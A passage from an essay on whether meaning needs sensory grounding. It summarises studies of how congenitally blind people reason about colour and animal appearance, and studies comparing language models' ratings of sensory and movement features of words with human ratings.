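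If Hutto and Myin are right, the brain's predictions about sensory input aren't an example of prediction producing content. Their view doesn't support the claim that brains represent and machines can't, because it implies that much of what the brain does lacks content too. They think content appears when people take part in shared practices, especially language, in which they can correct one another. A language model learns from the products of these practices, so it could perhaps acquire content by joining in, but predicting what participants write is not obviously a way of taking part.

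Their view is most plausible where the animal is in constant contact with the thing it responds to. It is harder to apply to a resting rat. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how the rat's place cells replay routes through places away from where it is resting. Researchers have linked this replay to memory and planning. If the replay guides a later choice of route, it seems to stand in for an absent place, which is much of what people mean by representation. But not every nervous system needs a detailed model of its surroundings. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and most of the variation in their activity reflects a largely built-in system for sequencing its movements.

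Supporters of active inference also disagree about what its models are. *A tale of two densities* argues that people have misinterpreted generative models by confusing active inference with brain-centred theories, and its subtitle calls active inference "enactive inference". The parity argument is therefore weaker if it relies on Friston's theory than if it relies on particular findings such as replay.

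### Colour without sight

People blind from birth provide a more direct test of what language can teach about colour, because their other senses don't reveal it. John Locke thought that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that "yellow" meant their texture.

Locke underestimated what blind people know about color. According to *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions*, many know that red is closer to orange than to green. Language also seems to pass on some odd associations. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who became blind early in life also judge red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

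*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. Sighted people and people born blind answered questions about the colours of real and invented objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and made similar inferences about objects nobody had ever seen, which someone who had only memorised a list of colours could not do. Language seems to have taught blind people how colour works better than it taught them which colour each thing is.

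*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined where such knowledge comes from. The researchers gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture and colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put the two together, then correlated the two groups' results. They also measured how consistently sighted people described each feature in words.

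| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though it is the easiest of the three features to put into words. This suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer appearance largely from what kind of animal something is and where it lives. For example, blind people sorted bats with mammals by texture and with birds by shape. This inference works badly for colour, since a polar bear and a swan are both white but have little else in common. Blind people's colour piles were correlated with how closely the animals are related (0.21), while those of sighted people were not (0.03).

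Group averages also hid individual differences. When participants put 13 animals in order of size, the blind and sighted groups' average orders were nearly identical. But individual blind participants agreed with a separate sighted group's ranking only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants. People may also know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort these foods into groups.

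These results count against the view that people must have sensed a property to think about it. A person born blind can reason about red, be wrong about what is red, and accept correction. They may not know what it is like to see red, but their thoughts can still be about it.

### Ratings of words by people and models

Language models that learned colour words from text alone also captured part of the similarity between colours. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on a much wider range of topics, using ratings that thousands of people had given to about 4,400 words. Seven of the rated features had no direct link to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower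 by smelling it, and five concerned movements of different body parts.

The researchers gave four chatbot models nearly the same instructions. The models' first responses included objections that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. The table gives the number of features for which they found no good evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

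| Model | Trained on images | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models matched people less closely on the senses and movement, but still captured some information about both. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation with people's average ratings of 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements.

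Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with vision, and they suggest that training on images helped. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute. That is difficult with these models because their developers have not published the details of their training, and the models may differ in more than their use of images. GPT-4 also came much closer than GPT-3.5 to individual people's ratings of taste. Taste ratings barely correlate with visual ones, so images are unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's improvement. Gemini, which was also trained on images, did not match people on any sense.

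Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gap in movement. People may rarely describe their movements in text, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. More text about movement would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study suggesting that fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improves the models' other ratings. That counts against a fixed limit on models without bodies, although the fine-tuning data came from people with bodies.

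The researchers collected most of their ratings from models available in 2023. They report that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, but the study can't show how the leading models of 2026 would do. All four of the main models had also had post-training, so the ratings don't isolate the effects of prediction. More fundamentally, the ratings measure what a model can report about human experience. A model that underestimates how much people use their hands with a flower is wrong about people and flowers, but its states may still be about them. Good ratings wouldn't settle the question either, because patterns in text might be enough to produce them.

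### One missing sense or all of them

Even if blind people can learn about colour from language, it does not follow that a language model can learn about everything that way, because blind people still have their other senses. People born blind have felt fur and feathers, so when they infer that a bat has fur, they know what fur feels like. They have also moved around, eaten, and talked with people about things that both could handle. A text-only model has none of these senses or experiences, which is why Harnad rejected the comparison.

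Blindness therefore shows that a person's thoughts can be about something they have never sensed, provided they have sensed other things. It leaves open whether a system with no senses could represent anything. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that informed people still disagree about how much grounding contributes to human meaning, so studies of people don't yet provide an agreed minimum of grounding that a machine would need.

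A fairer comparison would test models against blind people on colour, since both learn about it without seeing it. Researchers could ask both to sort the same animals by colour and judge whether two invented objects would match. If a text-only model made the same inferences as blind people, its lack of sight could not explain any remaining difference between them. If it failed where blind people succeeded, its lack of other senses would be one possible explanation, which researchers could test by training similar models with and without data from touch and movement.
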